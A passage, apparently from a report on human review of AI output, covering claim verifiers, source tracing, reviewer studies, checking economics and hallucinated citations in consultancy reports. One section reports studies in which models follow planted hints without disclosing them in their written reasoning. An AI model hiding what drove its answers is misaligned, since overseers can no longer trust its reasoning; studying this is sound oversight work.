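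The size of the improvement is much less certain than the order. Deletion lowered the share of faulty answers by 39 percentage points according to Qwen, 26 according to Llama and 4 according to Gemma. Qwen-2.5-32B was also the verifier that chose which claims to remove, so it would tend to approve answers that no longer contained anything it had flagged. Before any repair, the judges also flagged 74% to 98% of the answers that people had marked as clean.

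Even the rewriting method deleted more than half of the claims that the verifier sent for repair. Of the 3,014 claims, it replaced 913 with an acceptable rewrite and 459 with source text, and deleted the other 1,642. Text that passed the further check could also be irrelevant. In one restaurant summary, the replacement method swapped a claim about the "classy and casual" atmosphere for a source sentence about a menu that was "too scattered and overwhelming", so the summary no longer described the atmosphere.

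Wrong flags did more damage here than in cardiology because the verifier flagged about 27% of supported claims, compared with roughly 2% there. The system edited most of the clean answers, and deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each one it edited. The detector that selected the 916 answers also missed 203 others with marked faults, so no repair method was tried on them.

When a check wrongly flags a correct passage, the original text stays in place and a reviewer can dismiss the flag. If the system has already rewritten the passage, the reviewer sees a fluent sentence with no sign that it replaced a correct one. Masimov and colleagues therefore recommend recording each claim's verdict, the passage it was based on and the verifier's reason.

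## How a human reviewer traces a statement to its source

After the automatic checks, a person has to decide what stays in the final work. To trace a statement, the reviewer finds its source, reads enough to understand it, and decides whether it supports the statement as written. The steps are the same for flagged and unflagged statements, except that the reviewer tests the suspected fault first when a statement is flagged.

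### A flagged statement and an unflagged one

In an invented case, an AI writes a report for a city that is thinking of buying electric buses. The report relies on a 40-page evaluation of a trial. A verifier has flagged the first of these statements and passed the second:

1. "Energy cost 37.5% less per mile for the electric buses than for the diesel buses" (evaluation, page 14).
2. "Electric buses broke down less often than diesel buses in 2025, with 4 breakdowns against 9, so an all-electric fleet will need fewer repairs" (evaluation, page 22).

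The verifier flagged 37.5% because the number doesn't appear in the source. Page 14 gives an energy cost of $0.50 per mile for the electric buses and $0.80 for the diesel ones, so the reviewer redoes the calculation and gets (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.80 = 37.5%. The figure is right and the flag is a false alarm. Before dismissing it, the reviewer reads the rest of the page and finds that the costs come from one route between January and June 2025. A reader of the draft could easily assume they cover a whole city for a whole year, so the reviewer keeps the percentage and adds the route and the months.

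The second statement looks safer because page 22 gives 4 breakdowns for the electric buses and 9 for the diesel ones. A check that only searches the source for the numbers would find both. The reviewer still reads the surrounding pages and compares the draft with the source point by point.

| | Draft | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Electric buses in general | Six new electric buses on one flat route |
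| Date | 2025 | January to June 2025 |
| Unit | Number of breakdowns | Number of breakdowns, with the miles driven on page 23 |
| Strength of wording | "will need fewer repairs" | "may need fewer repairs" |

The unit matters most, because the electric buses drove 50,000 miles and the diesel buses 180,000 (page 23). Per 100,000 miles, the electric buses broke down 8 times and the diesel buses 5 times, while the draft implies that the electric buses broke down less often. Thirteen breakdowns are too few to show that either type is more reliable, though, so the reviewer shouldn't simply reverse the statement.

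The reviewer then checks whether the conclusion follows. Even if the electric buses had broken down less per mile, the prediction would hold only if they were as reliable on the city's hills and stayed so as they aged. Six new buses on a flat route can't show either, so the reviewer must remove the prediction.

Finally, the reviewer records the decision. A useful entry might read "Pages 22–23: counts correct, distances differ, 8 against 5 breakdowns per 100,000 miles. Comparison corrected, prediction deleted", with a name, a date and the version of the evaluation. A colleague can then check the decision without repeating the search, and can tell statements that somebody examined and accepted from those that nobody examined, which look identical in the finished report.

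### What the automatic stage has to hand over

Much of the work in this example is finding the right pages. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed and Banerjee (2026) argue that the main effort in checking an AI agent's research report is tracing its claims to their sources, rather than reading it. They propose measuring that effort directly, along with how many claims have a recorded source, how well the sources support the claims, and whether the system shows conflicting evidence.

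The automatic stage can save the reviewer most of this searching if it hands over five things for each statement.

| Item | For the statement on energy costs |
|---|---|
| Claim | The exact sentence and its place in the draft |
| Passage | The two costs per mile, with the paragraph around them |
| Location | The evaluation, its version and page 14 |
| Calculation | (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.80 = 37.5% |
| Reason for the flag | "37.5% does not appear in the passage" |

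A recorded calculation lets the reviewer dismiss this flag in seconds instead of guessing which numbers produced 37.5%. The reviewer also needs the reason for the flag, because "unsupported" alone could refer to the percentage, the type of bus or the unit.

*Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes SCILIRE, a working system that automates part of this tracing for experts checking data that an AI has extracted from scientific papers. For each entry, it shows how closely the wording matches the paper, retrieves the three most relevant paragraphs by keyword search, and bolds the matching words. A close match only means that the wording is similar, so the misleading sentence about breakdowns would probably score well.

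It is harder to decide how much of the source to show. In a small study in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people checked AI answers with BLIP, a tool that picks out the text behind an answer. They judged the amount of text to be right 82% of the time. They found long passages hard to interpret even when every part was necessary, and when a passage was insufficient, they often went back to searching the document for keywords. People sometimes need less context than a model does. For example, they could tell that "we employed 29,239 people" referred to Amazon without seeing the earlier sentence that named the company. For the statement about breakdowns, a reviewer needs more context, because the decisive figures are on the next page. A short passage with a link to its place in the full document would work in both cases.

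A better display doesn't guarantee that people act on what it shows. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that splits an AI's answer and the underlying papers into claims, then marks answer claims without support and paper claims that the answer leaves out. In a study, 26 researchers edited AI-written text with this interface and with ordinary citations. They trusted the AI less when they used PaperTrail, but they didn't change its text any more than they did with ordinary citations. The time limit and the crowded screen probably contributed. The amount of editing is also a crude measure, because changing one digit can fix a serious error.

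Ordinary citations help even less if nobody opens them. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people hovered over only about 22% of ChatGPT's references and clicked on about 12%, and other systems' references got even less attention. Most people were still satisfied with the answers. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which simply showing sources made people more confident in an AI's answers. Checking the sources helped people tell when to rely on an answer, though some over-reliance remained.

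### Full document, passages or an explanation

An experiment at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared three kinds of help for a reviewer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each person judged 15 answers, such as a study's location or main finding, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers had prompted a model to write plausible wrong answers, then edited them to match the style of the correct ones.

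One third of the participants could open the full article. Another third saw only the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search. The rest saw only an explanation written by an AI model.

| Help | Average time | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (calculated) | Correct answers rejected (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
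| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% | 2% |

The times cover only judgements that were right. The last two columns are arithmetic from the published averages, on the assumption that exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong. If people accept a share c of the correct answers and catch a share d of the wrong ones, then

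accuracy = 0.7c + 0.3d, and acceptance = 0.7c + 0.3(1 − d).

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes c and gives

d = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6.

For the full article, d = 0.5 + (0.857 − 0.715) / 0.6 = 0.74. The results agree with the researchers' separate analysis of the wrong answers, in which people with explanations did 1.18 standard deviations worse than those with the full article and 1.78 worse than those with passages. The calculated gaps, 33 and 40 percentage points, are in the same order.

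Overall accuracy barely shows this difference. The three groups scored within five points of each other, a gap that could be due to chance. People with explanations missed more errors but made up for it by accepting nearly every correct answer. In a set of 100 answers with 30 errors, people with explanations would miss about 18, compared with 8 for people with the article and 6 for people with passages.

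The passages group caught the most errors partly because it rejected more answers of every kind. That does little harm when 30% of the answers are wrong. But if the same people checked 1,000 statements, 20 of them wrong, and rejected correct and incorrect ones at the same rates as before, they would catch about 16 errors and reject roughly 155 correct statements.

The explanations were also less neutral than they appeared. Participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but the prompt told the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate". Sometimes the model produced explanations of why the answer was wrong anyway, and the researchers left those in. The 40% therefore reflects what happens when people mistake a justification of an answer for a check of it. A model told to look for faults might mislead them less.

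The participants were members of the public with no stake in the data, and a lawyer or an analyst might read an explanation more critically. The three kinds of help led to similar accuracy for short answers, such as a place name. For lists and summaries, however, people with the full article did significantly better than people with explanations, and possibly better than people with passages. A summary can draw on text from all over an article, and three paragraphs may not include all of it. Irons and colleagues suggest letting users choose among several kinds of help, which none of their participants could do.

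### Sending uncertain statements to people

When an organisation has too many statements for people to trace, it can let an AI checker decide the ones it scores with high confidence and send the rest to people. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from Gemini chatbot answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained raters supplied the answer key, with three votes on each sentence.

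The AI checker, based on the older model Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It repeated this process 50 times per sentence, and a program discarded the runs with formatting faults. The most common verdict among the remaining runs became the checker's answer, and the share of those runs with that verdict became its confidence. For example, if 30 of 33 usable runs gave the verdict "accurate", the confidence was 91%. The 280 sentences with a confidence of 62% or less, about one in seven, went to people.

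| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| People, majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI checker | 87.7% |
| AI checker, with uncertain sentences sent to people | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall, but on sentences where the AI had low confidence, they scored 71.3% and the AI scored 60.5%. Sending people only those sentences therefore improved overall accuracy.

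The published figures show that the AI alone misjudged about 236 sentences. In the best set-up, about 167 wrong verdicts remained, and about 125 of those were on sentences the AI was confident about, so no person saw them. When the AI repeats a mistake in every run, its confidence doesn't reveal the mistake, so people would also have to read a sample of the confident verdicts, perhaps those that a different verifier disputes.

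Two features of the study make the gains look larger than an ordinary organisation should expect. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, and they had several people judge each uncertain sentence by majority vote. With one person per sentence, the published individual scores imply an overall accuracy of about 88.7% without help and 89.6% with evidence, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

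### Why evidence helped more than verdicts

In another experiment, Jain and colleagues gave nine groups different parts of the AI checker's output and had a tenth group work without help. The next table compares three of the groups on the 280 uncertain sentences.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
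| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% (calculated) | 69.8% |

The verdict and reasoning helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. It was wrong on four in ten of these sentences, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. The quotations also helped when the AI was right, but did no measurable harm when it was wrong. A quotation can be accurate and relevant even if the checker drew the wrong conclusion from it, and a person who sees only the quotation has to draw their own. In the bus report, the distances on page 23 would help a reviewer even if the verifier that found them had passed the statement.

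Irons and colleagues link their results to earlier research on automation, which found that people usually benefit when a machine gathers information for them. When the machine also recommends a decision, people tend to pay less attention and miss more of its errors.

People who saw a verdict together with a confidence score over-relied on the AI, even though its confidence was never above 62% on these sentences and the interface repeatedly warned that the information could be misleading. A verdict by itself misled people less, and the effect was too small to rule out chance. In a separate test, the researchers offered people double pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them.

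Search results without selected quotations made no clear difference. Neither did a "debate" format, which showed people one AI-written argument for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate". People did not over-rely on the debate, but their accuracy was 64.9%, no better than without help. They may have ignored it because it had the most text to read.

Evidence helped less as people gained practice. In a later round, individuals working without help were 82.7% accurate on the full set, up from 75.1%. They scored 74.1% on the uncertain sentences, and evidence no longer raised that score. Seeing the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. When people reviewed the uncertain sentences, overall accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence.

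The rise from 89.3% to 91.3% is harder to interpret because the people who saw evidence did the task later than those who didn't, and many of them had taken part before, so some of the two points may come from practice. The rise from 67.3% to 73.3% is the stronger result because those two groups worked at the same time. It supports showing evidence to newcomers, but experienced reviewers may gain little beyond faster access to the source.

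### Missing steps in an argument

The statement about bus breakdowns depends on the unstated premise that both kinds of bus drove about the same distance. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often people notice such gaps. They showed each of 800 people one image of a social situation with a short description, an AI's step-by-step reasoning and its moral verdict, and asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

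Some of the explanations were sound. In others, the researchers had removed a necessary step, made one step contradict another, or added a detail that wasn't in the image or text. People reported an error in 69.0% of the explanations with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail and 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations.

Six AI models all had difficulty finding missing steps. They caught only 30% to 68% of them, compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions and 50% to 88% of the invented details. In a test with five attempts per explanation, 58% of the missing steps still went undetected in all five.

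A missing premise leaves nothing in the text to check. Readers may also supply the premise without noticing, for example by assuming that the two groups of buses drove equally far. In some test cases, the missing step may have been so obvious that leaving it out was harmless, which would make people's 39.4% look worse than it is.

For AI judges, the wording of the question made a large difference.

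| Instruction to the AI judge | Missing steps caught | Contradictions caught | Invented details caught | Sound explanations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for any factual or logical error | 31% | 75% | 82% | 20% |
| Look for three defined kinds of error | 79% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| Also check for a missing premise | 90% | 82% | 80% | 50% |

Defining the three kinds of error more than doubled the share of missing steps that the judge caught, without adding false alarms. Telling the judge to look for missing premises caught a few more, but it then flagged half of the sound explanations. Human reviewers could similarly write down what else must be true for a conclusion to follow, then look for each item in the source. Park and colleagues did not test whether this helps people.

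People reported fewer errors when the AI reached the verdict they expected. When it did, they reported an error in 31% of the explanations with a missing step and 4% of the sound ones, compared with 48% and 27% when the verdict was unexpected. The gap between flawed and sound explanations shrank from 27 to 21 percentage points, so an unexpected verdict made people more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart. A reviewer should therefore trace the conclusions they agree with as carefully as the ones they doubt.

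People also reported errors more often when the wording was cautious. They reported an error in 50.4% of explanations with words such as "might" or "possibly", and in 40.5% of those with confident words such as "clearly" or "without doubt". These averages appear to include the sound explanations, so part of the difference may come from fewer false alarms when the wording was confident. The participants were members of the public and the questions were moral ones, so experts checking a technical argument may do better.

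### Written reasoning as a trail

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but reviewers often can't see this text when the model is commercial, so they can't use it to find out where a statement came from. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of human-rights cases, distinguishes the internal reasoning, which the customer pays for, from the short summary that the provider may return and the written answer. For the OpenAI models in that study, the internal reasoning was never visible and the summary was often empty.

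Even when the full text of a model's reasoning is available, it may leave out what determined the answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". If the model switches to A, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint and relies on it. Redwood Research's *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026) ran this test on thirty models. All of them followed some wrong hints, although Anthropic had reported that its recent models hardly used hints any more.

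The models less often disclosed that they had used a hint when it pointed to the right answer. The median gap in disclosure between wrong and right hints was 34 percentage points, or 19 after the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes got right without help. One possible reason is that a convincing independent argument is easier to write for a correct answer. The newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them, but for these and other recent models the researchers could read only summaries, which may have left the hint out. The results also depended on the judge. Claude 3 Opus rated much less of the reasoning as honest than Claude Opus 4.8 did in the same transcripts.

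Models also keep writing out reasoning after they have reached an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the internal activations of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B to predict the final answer while each model was still reasoning. On easier questions, which mostly required recall, the probes could often predict the answer long before another model could predict it from the text. Stopping there once the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80%, with similar accuracy. On difficult science questions it cut the text by about 30%, and the written steps followed the model's progress more closely. The text is therefore a better guide to how a model solved a hard problem than to how it recalled a fact, and many of the statements a reviewer has to trace are recalled facts.

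A reviewer also can't reliably tell which steps mattered to the final answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues measured how much each step mattered for small Qwen3 models on mathematics problems in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). They restarted the model 50 times from each point in its reasoning and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark changed nothing, but the second led it to a wrong sign in the position of a point and raised the chance of reaching its final answer from about 52% to 94%. AI judges that read only the text picked out such steps better than a simple baseline, but far worse than the data allowed.

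*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found large differences between 16 models in how often individual steps in the written reasoning were necessary for the answer. For OpenAI's o4-mini, 74% to 88% of steps were necessary on five of six tasks, while the figure was below 18% for general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4. A low figure doesn't prove that the written reasoning is false, because a model may be able to recover a missing step from the others.

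A log of the documents an AI agent opened and the code it ran is better evidence of where a number came from than the model's reasoning, provided the surrounding software, not the model, writes the log. But a log entry for page 22 of the bus evaluation would show only that the agent opened the page. The model's reasoning can still give the reviewer a claim to check. If it included the sentence "both types of bus drove similar distances", the reviewer could compare that with page 23 and find the error, whether or not the model had relied on that claim.

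## How much reviewers check and what gets past them

In the CSIRO experiment, people with the full article took 46 seconds on average to judge a statement. At that pace, checking a report with 200 statements would take about two and a half hours, so a reviewer has to decide how much checking is worthwhile.

### When another minute of checking pays

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search, with a formula from search theory. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

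1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there (it has nothing to do with Cohen's κ). If κ is 5 minutes, the reviewer has a 63% chance of finding the error in 5 minutes, 86% in 10 and 95% in 15. Each further minute brings less than the one before.

| Symbol | Meaning | Lijo's example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that a draft contains an error | Varies |
| κ | Average minutes needed to find an error that is there | 5 |
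| R | Minutes needed to repair an error once found | 10 |
| c | Minutes of work that an escaped error causes later | 600 |

Finding an error saves c − R minutes, here 590. In the first minute, the reviewer finds one with a probability of about q/κ. That minute pays for itself only if (q/κ) × (c − R) is more than 1, so checking pays only if

q > κ / (c − R) = 5 / 590 = 0.85%.

If fewer than one draft in 118 contains an error, sending the drafts out unchecked and dealing with the occasional failure takes less work than checking them. This threshold assumes that each error that gets through causes 10 hours of work. If it caused 100 hours, checking would save work even if only about one draft in 1,200 were faulty.

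### Why better drafts may not reduce escaped errors

The reviewer can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop. After V minutes, the chance that the draft still contains an undetected error is q × e^(−V/κ). Another minute of checking is worthwhile while that chance is above 0.85%, so the reviewer stops at 0.85% regardless of how good the draft was. The best checking time is κ × ln(q / 0.85%).

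| Drafts that contain an error | Best checking time | Drafts sent out with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

An organisation that switches from a model with errors in 10% of drafts to one with errors in 2% saves 8 minutes per draft, but its clients receive as many errors as before. Clients receive fewer errors when the errors are easier for reviewers to find. If direct links to the source passages halved κ to 2.5 minutes, the share of drafts sent out with an error would fall to 0.42%.

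This result depends on the assumptions that each draft has at most one error that matters, the reviewer raises no false alarms, repairs never introduce new errors, and the reviewer knows q and decides in advance how long to check. When Lijo instead let the reviewer stop at the first error found, the share of faulty drafts sent out was 0.60% when 30% of drafts had an error and 0.84% when 2% did, so slightly more errors got through with the better model. With two other detection formulas, the share also changed with q.

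The model also assumes κ stays the same as drafts improve. If a better AI model makes only subtle errors that take 10 minutes to find, the threshold rises to 1.7% and twice as many errors can escape. The formula also implies that a reviewer who spends enough time will find every error, which isn't true of omissions that leave no trace in the text.

Trusting the AI too much wastes more time than being too cautious, even though it seems efficient. Suppose 30% of drafts have an error but the reviewer believes that 3% do. The reviewer then checks each draft for 6 minutes instead of 18 and sends out 8.5% of drafts with an error instead of 0.85%. Counting the later work, this mistake wastes 33.5 minutes per draft. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate tenfold wastes only 7 minutes per draft.

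Proving that drafts no longer need checking also takes a lot of work. An organisation would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind without finding an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%.

### AI reviewers with a false error rate

Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each draft was a short brief with nine figures from the latest quarterly filings of three US companies, and some drafts had one planted error, such as a figure for the wrong period. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's statement at a time. Its prompt set the time for a lookup at 3 minutes and the time lost to a missed error at 10 hours, so checking all nine lines saved time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts were faulty.

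When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose. The model predicts a gradual increase, whereas in 96% of reviews the reviewer looked up either none of the nine lines or all of them. At a 2% error rate, it looked up nothing in three quarters of the reviews, and from 10% upwards it looked up every line in every review.

Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts, 30% of which were faulty, under three different prompts.

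| What the prompt gave as the error rate | Reviews without any lookup (of 40) | Briefs sent out with a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, the true rate | 0 | 0% |
| 3% | 29 | 22.5% |
| 3%, with a warning to treat such claims as unverified | 26 or more | 17.5% |

Only 12 of the 40 drafts contained an error, so the 22.5% means that 9 of the 12 got through. Errors got through only when the reviewer hadn't looked up any line that exposed them. The warning hardly helped, since in 26 reviews the reviewer noted that the 3% was unverified and then checked nothing.

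The experiment tested one model, not people, on one kind of task, with planted errors and with the costs written into the prompt. Even so, an organisation that configures an AI reviewer this way should be careful about any accuracy figure it puts in the prompt, particularly one supplied by a vendor or measured on a different kind of document.

Too much checking also wastes time and money. The drafting model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. Given 20 of its drafts without any stated error rate, the reviewer checked every line and corrected nothing. Drafting and reviewing together cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the brief alone, and took 3.2 times as long.

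### What is known about people

Human reviewers have a reason to check less carefully, because checking uses up much of the time that AI saves. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to judge an AI's version of it.

Lijo also reanalysed an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4, now an old model, handled it badly.

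| Help | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 minutes | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 minutes | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting | 26.2 minutes | 60.0% |

The consultants with both kinds of help saved 11.5 minutes each but gave wrong answers 24.5 percentage points more often. The help saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than 47 minutes to correct (11.5 / 0.245). Too much trust in GPT-4 would explain this pattern, but so would low stakes, since no real business depended on the answers.

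Few studies examine how people check AI output. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of people using AI for a task. All 18 examined whether people relied on the AI, but only 6 examined whether they verified its answers. The review found that general warnings had weak and mixed effects. In one study, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better, helping people catch errors in three kinds of task.

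People's reports of their own checking are weak evidence of how carefully they check. In a study by the research group METR, software developers' estimates of how much AI had sped up their work were off by about 40 percentage points, and people may be no better at judging how carefully they read.

Reviewers may also miss more errors when errors are rare. Lijo cites a 2005 *Nature* paper by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, who found that people searching images often miss items that seldom appear. If the same happens with text, reviewers would miss a larger share of the errors when a better model writes the drafts, which would offset part of the improvement. No one seems to have measured this directly in people reviewing AI drafts. In the CSIRO experiment, 30% of the answers were wrong, so errors were not rare, and Lijo's test of different error rates had at most one faulty draft at each of the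 lowest rates.

Having several reviewers doesn't ensure that anyone checks a particular detail. According to Fortune (2026), at least three reviewers had read each of the 53 NeurIPS papers in which GPTZero found invented citations. But peer reviewers mainly judge the research, so they might have caught more of these citations if asked to check the references.

### Work that no check has flagged

An automatic check changes how long a reviewer should spend on a draft. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts contain an error, and the check flags 80 of these and 90 of the 900 correct ones. Of the 830 drafts it doesn't flag, 20 are faulty, or 2.4%. That is still above Lijo's threshold of 0.85%, so a reviewer should spend about 5 minutes on an unflagged draft, compared with 12 without the check. A reviewer who assumes unflagged drafts are correct sends out all 20 faulty ones. The errors the check missed may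 also be harder for a person to find, so 5 minutes may catch fewer of them than the formula predicts.

A simulation of SNAP, the US food assistance programme, shows what an agency might lose by reviewing only flagged cases. From October 2027, states that make too many payment errors will have to cover part of the benefits themselves. The limit is an error rate of 6%, counting both overpayments and underpayments as a share of all benefits. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, used official audits of cases from 2024 to compare ways of reviewing cases before payment. Applicants and caseworkers made the errors in these cases, and the simulated AI only looked for them.

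| What reviewers check | Jurisdictions that get below 6% (of 27) |
|---|---|
| Only the points that the AI flags | 19 |
| Cases that a statistical model rates as risky, without AI flags | 25 |
| The AI's flags first, then unflagged cases in order of risk | 26 |

The AI in the simulation can flag a wage that doesn't match the pay slip, but not income from a job that the applicant never mentioned. In Massachusetts, reviewers who checked only flagged cases ran out of them before the error rate fell below 6%. Checking unflagged cases as well allowed them to get below that rate. The flags were still useful, because choosing cases by risk alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combined method.

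These results rest on assumed detection rates, which nobody has measured. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in the file, that 80% of its flags are right, and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors flagged. Reviewers who checked only the flags would then correct 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the visible errors and none of the invisible ones. Chohlas-Wood also assumed that searching one part of an unflagged case takes twice as long as checking a flag and succeeds half the time.

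When Chohlas-Wood changed which kinds of error the AI could detect, the number of jurisdictions that succeeded by reviewing only flagged cases ranged from 14 to 27. When some unflagged cases were reviewed too, the number stayed between 25 and 27. Reviewing some unflagged work therefore helps protect an organisation that doesn't know what its checker misses.

The District of Columbia failed under every method. It needed to remove 57% of its wrongly paid dollars, but the combined method removed 55%. One reason was that reviewers in the simulation dealt only with the flagged point in each flagged case. A reviewer who corrects only the flagged number in a report could likewise miss a mistake in the next sentence.

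### What review of a legal text can't find

Lawyers have a professional duty to check AI output, but the rules don't specify how much. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, advises them to match their checking to the tool and the task. It allows less checking if earlier tests of the tool give a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". Williams objects that lawyers have almost no such evidence, because published studies don't measure how severe a tool's errors are or how easily a reviewer would notice them. A lawyer who has used a tool to summarise short documents may know little about how well it drafts arguments from long ones.

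A firm's own rules may not help either. In the US case *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer filed documents containing hallucinations even though their firm's written policy required independent verification of AI output. The policy didn't specify how much checking that tool and task needed. The court ordered the lawyer to attend training courses on AI.

Even a lawyer who checks every sentence can miss an omission. In an invented case, an AI drafts a brief arguing that a tenant may withhold rent, but leaves out last year's ruling to the contrary by the appeal court that binds this judge. Redoing the research to find that ruling takes four steps:

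1. Read the client's file and write down the facts that matter, without using the draft.
2. List the legal questions that those facts raise.
3. Search for the statutes and decisions that bind this court, including later ones that overrule or limit the cases in the draft.
4. Compare the results with the draft.

The first step matters because the AI may also have left out a fact, such as a clause in the lease. Omissions do happen in practice, and a New York judge has named the neglect of binding appeal-court decisions as a major fault of AI-written filings. Together, the steps are most of the work the AI was supposed to save.

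Williams slightly overstates the case in concluding that reviewing the output can't fulfil the duty "even in principle" where omissions are concerned. An experienced housing lawyer may already know the missing decision, and some gaps are visible in the text, as when a contract refers to a schedule that isn't attached. But a lawyer new to the field has neither advantage. People who represent themselves are even worse off, because they have to certify the same review as a lawyer where a judge has adopted New York's model rule.

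Lawyers can avoid some of this work by using AI only for tasks they can verify, such as summarising a document they have read. A second AI could also research the case from the facts, without seeing the draft, and a program could list the court decisions that only one of the two AIs found. Both AIs could still miss the same decision.

### Errors that reached publication

In July 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government a 237-page report on the welfare system that cited nonexistent papers and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Fortune (2025) reports that a researcher named Rudge became suspicious because the report credited a law professor with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model, and maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected.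 It had to refund part of the $290,000 fee.

*Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a second case. A Canadian news outlet, The Independent, found invented papers cited in a 526-page health-care report for which Newfoundland and Labrador had paid nearly $1.6 million. Some of these citations listed real researchers who had never worked together as co-authors. Deloitte Canada replied that it stood behind its recommendations and had used AI only to support a small number of citations. But The Independent reported that the report's cost-effectiveness analyses drew on invented papers.

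EY Canada recalled a report in May 2026 after an investigation found that up to 60% of its references were hallucinated. According to AB magazine, the report also contradicted itself, valuing the world's unused loyalty points at $60 billion to $100 billion in its summary and at more than $200 billion on a later page.

#### KPMG's 45 references

The best-documented case is a KPMG report of October 2025 on how companies use AI agents. In *Chasing the Hallucinations*, GPTZero checked the report's 45 references and found that 5 were accurate, 28 had altered titles or other details, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero sells the checker it used, so it benefits from finding errors, but the *Financial Times* verified its findings, according to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI*.

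GPTZero also compared the 33 traceable sources with the claims they were meant to support. Counting its verdicts gives this picture.

| Reference | Source supports the claim | Supports part of it | Doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Altered (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

Only one of the five accurate references fully supported its claim, while 11 of the altered ones did. Checking that a source exists therefore finds largely different faults from checking that it supports the text. For example, the source cited for a claim about AI agents at the Japanese railway company JR East was a real 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI.

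The organizations described in KPMG's report could have corrected it before publication. Constantin (2026) writes in *KPMG pulled its AI report* that the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed its claims about them. KPMG withdrew the report, said it took accuracy seriously, and began reviewing how the report came to be published.

#### PwC and Accenture

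A later investigation in GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* series covered four reports by PwC Middle East, published between 2024 and 2026. Only four of their references met GPTZero's definition of a fake, so a reference checker would have found little wrong. Claims that the cited sources didn't support were a bigger problem. One report said that the governments of Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia used a PwC system called Citizen Pulse, but none of the cited pages mentioned it. Another said that China had 13 million public charging points for electric cars, but the figure in the cited source was 3.58 million.

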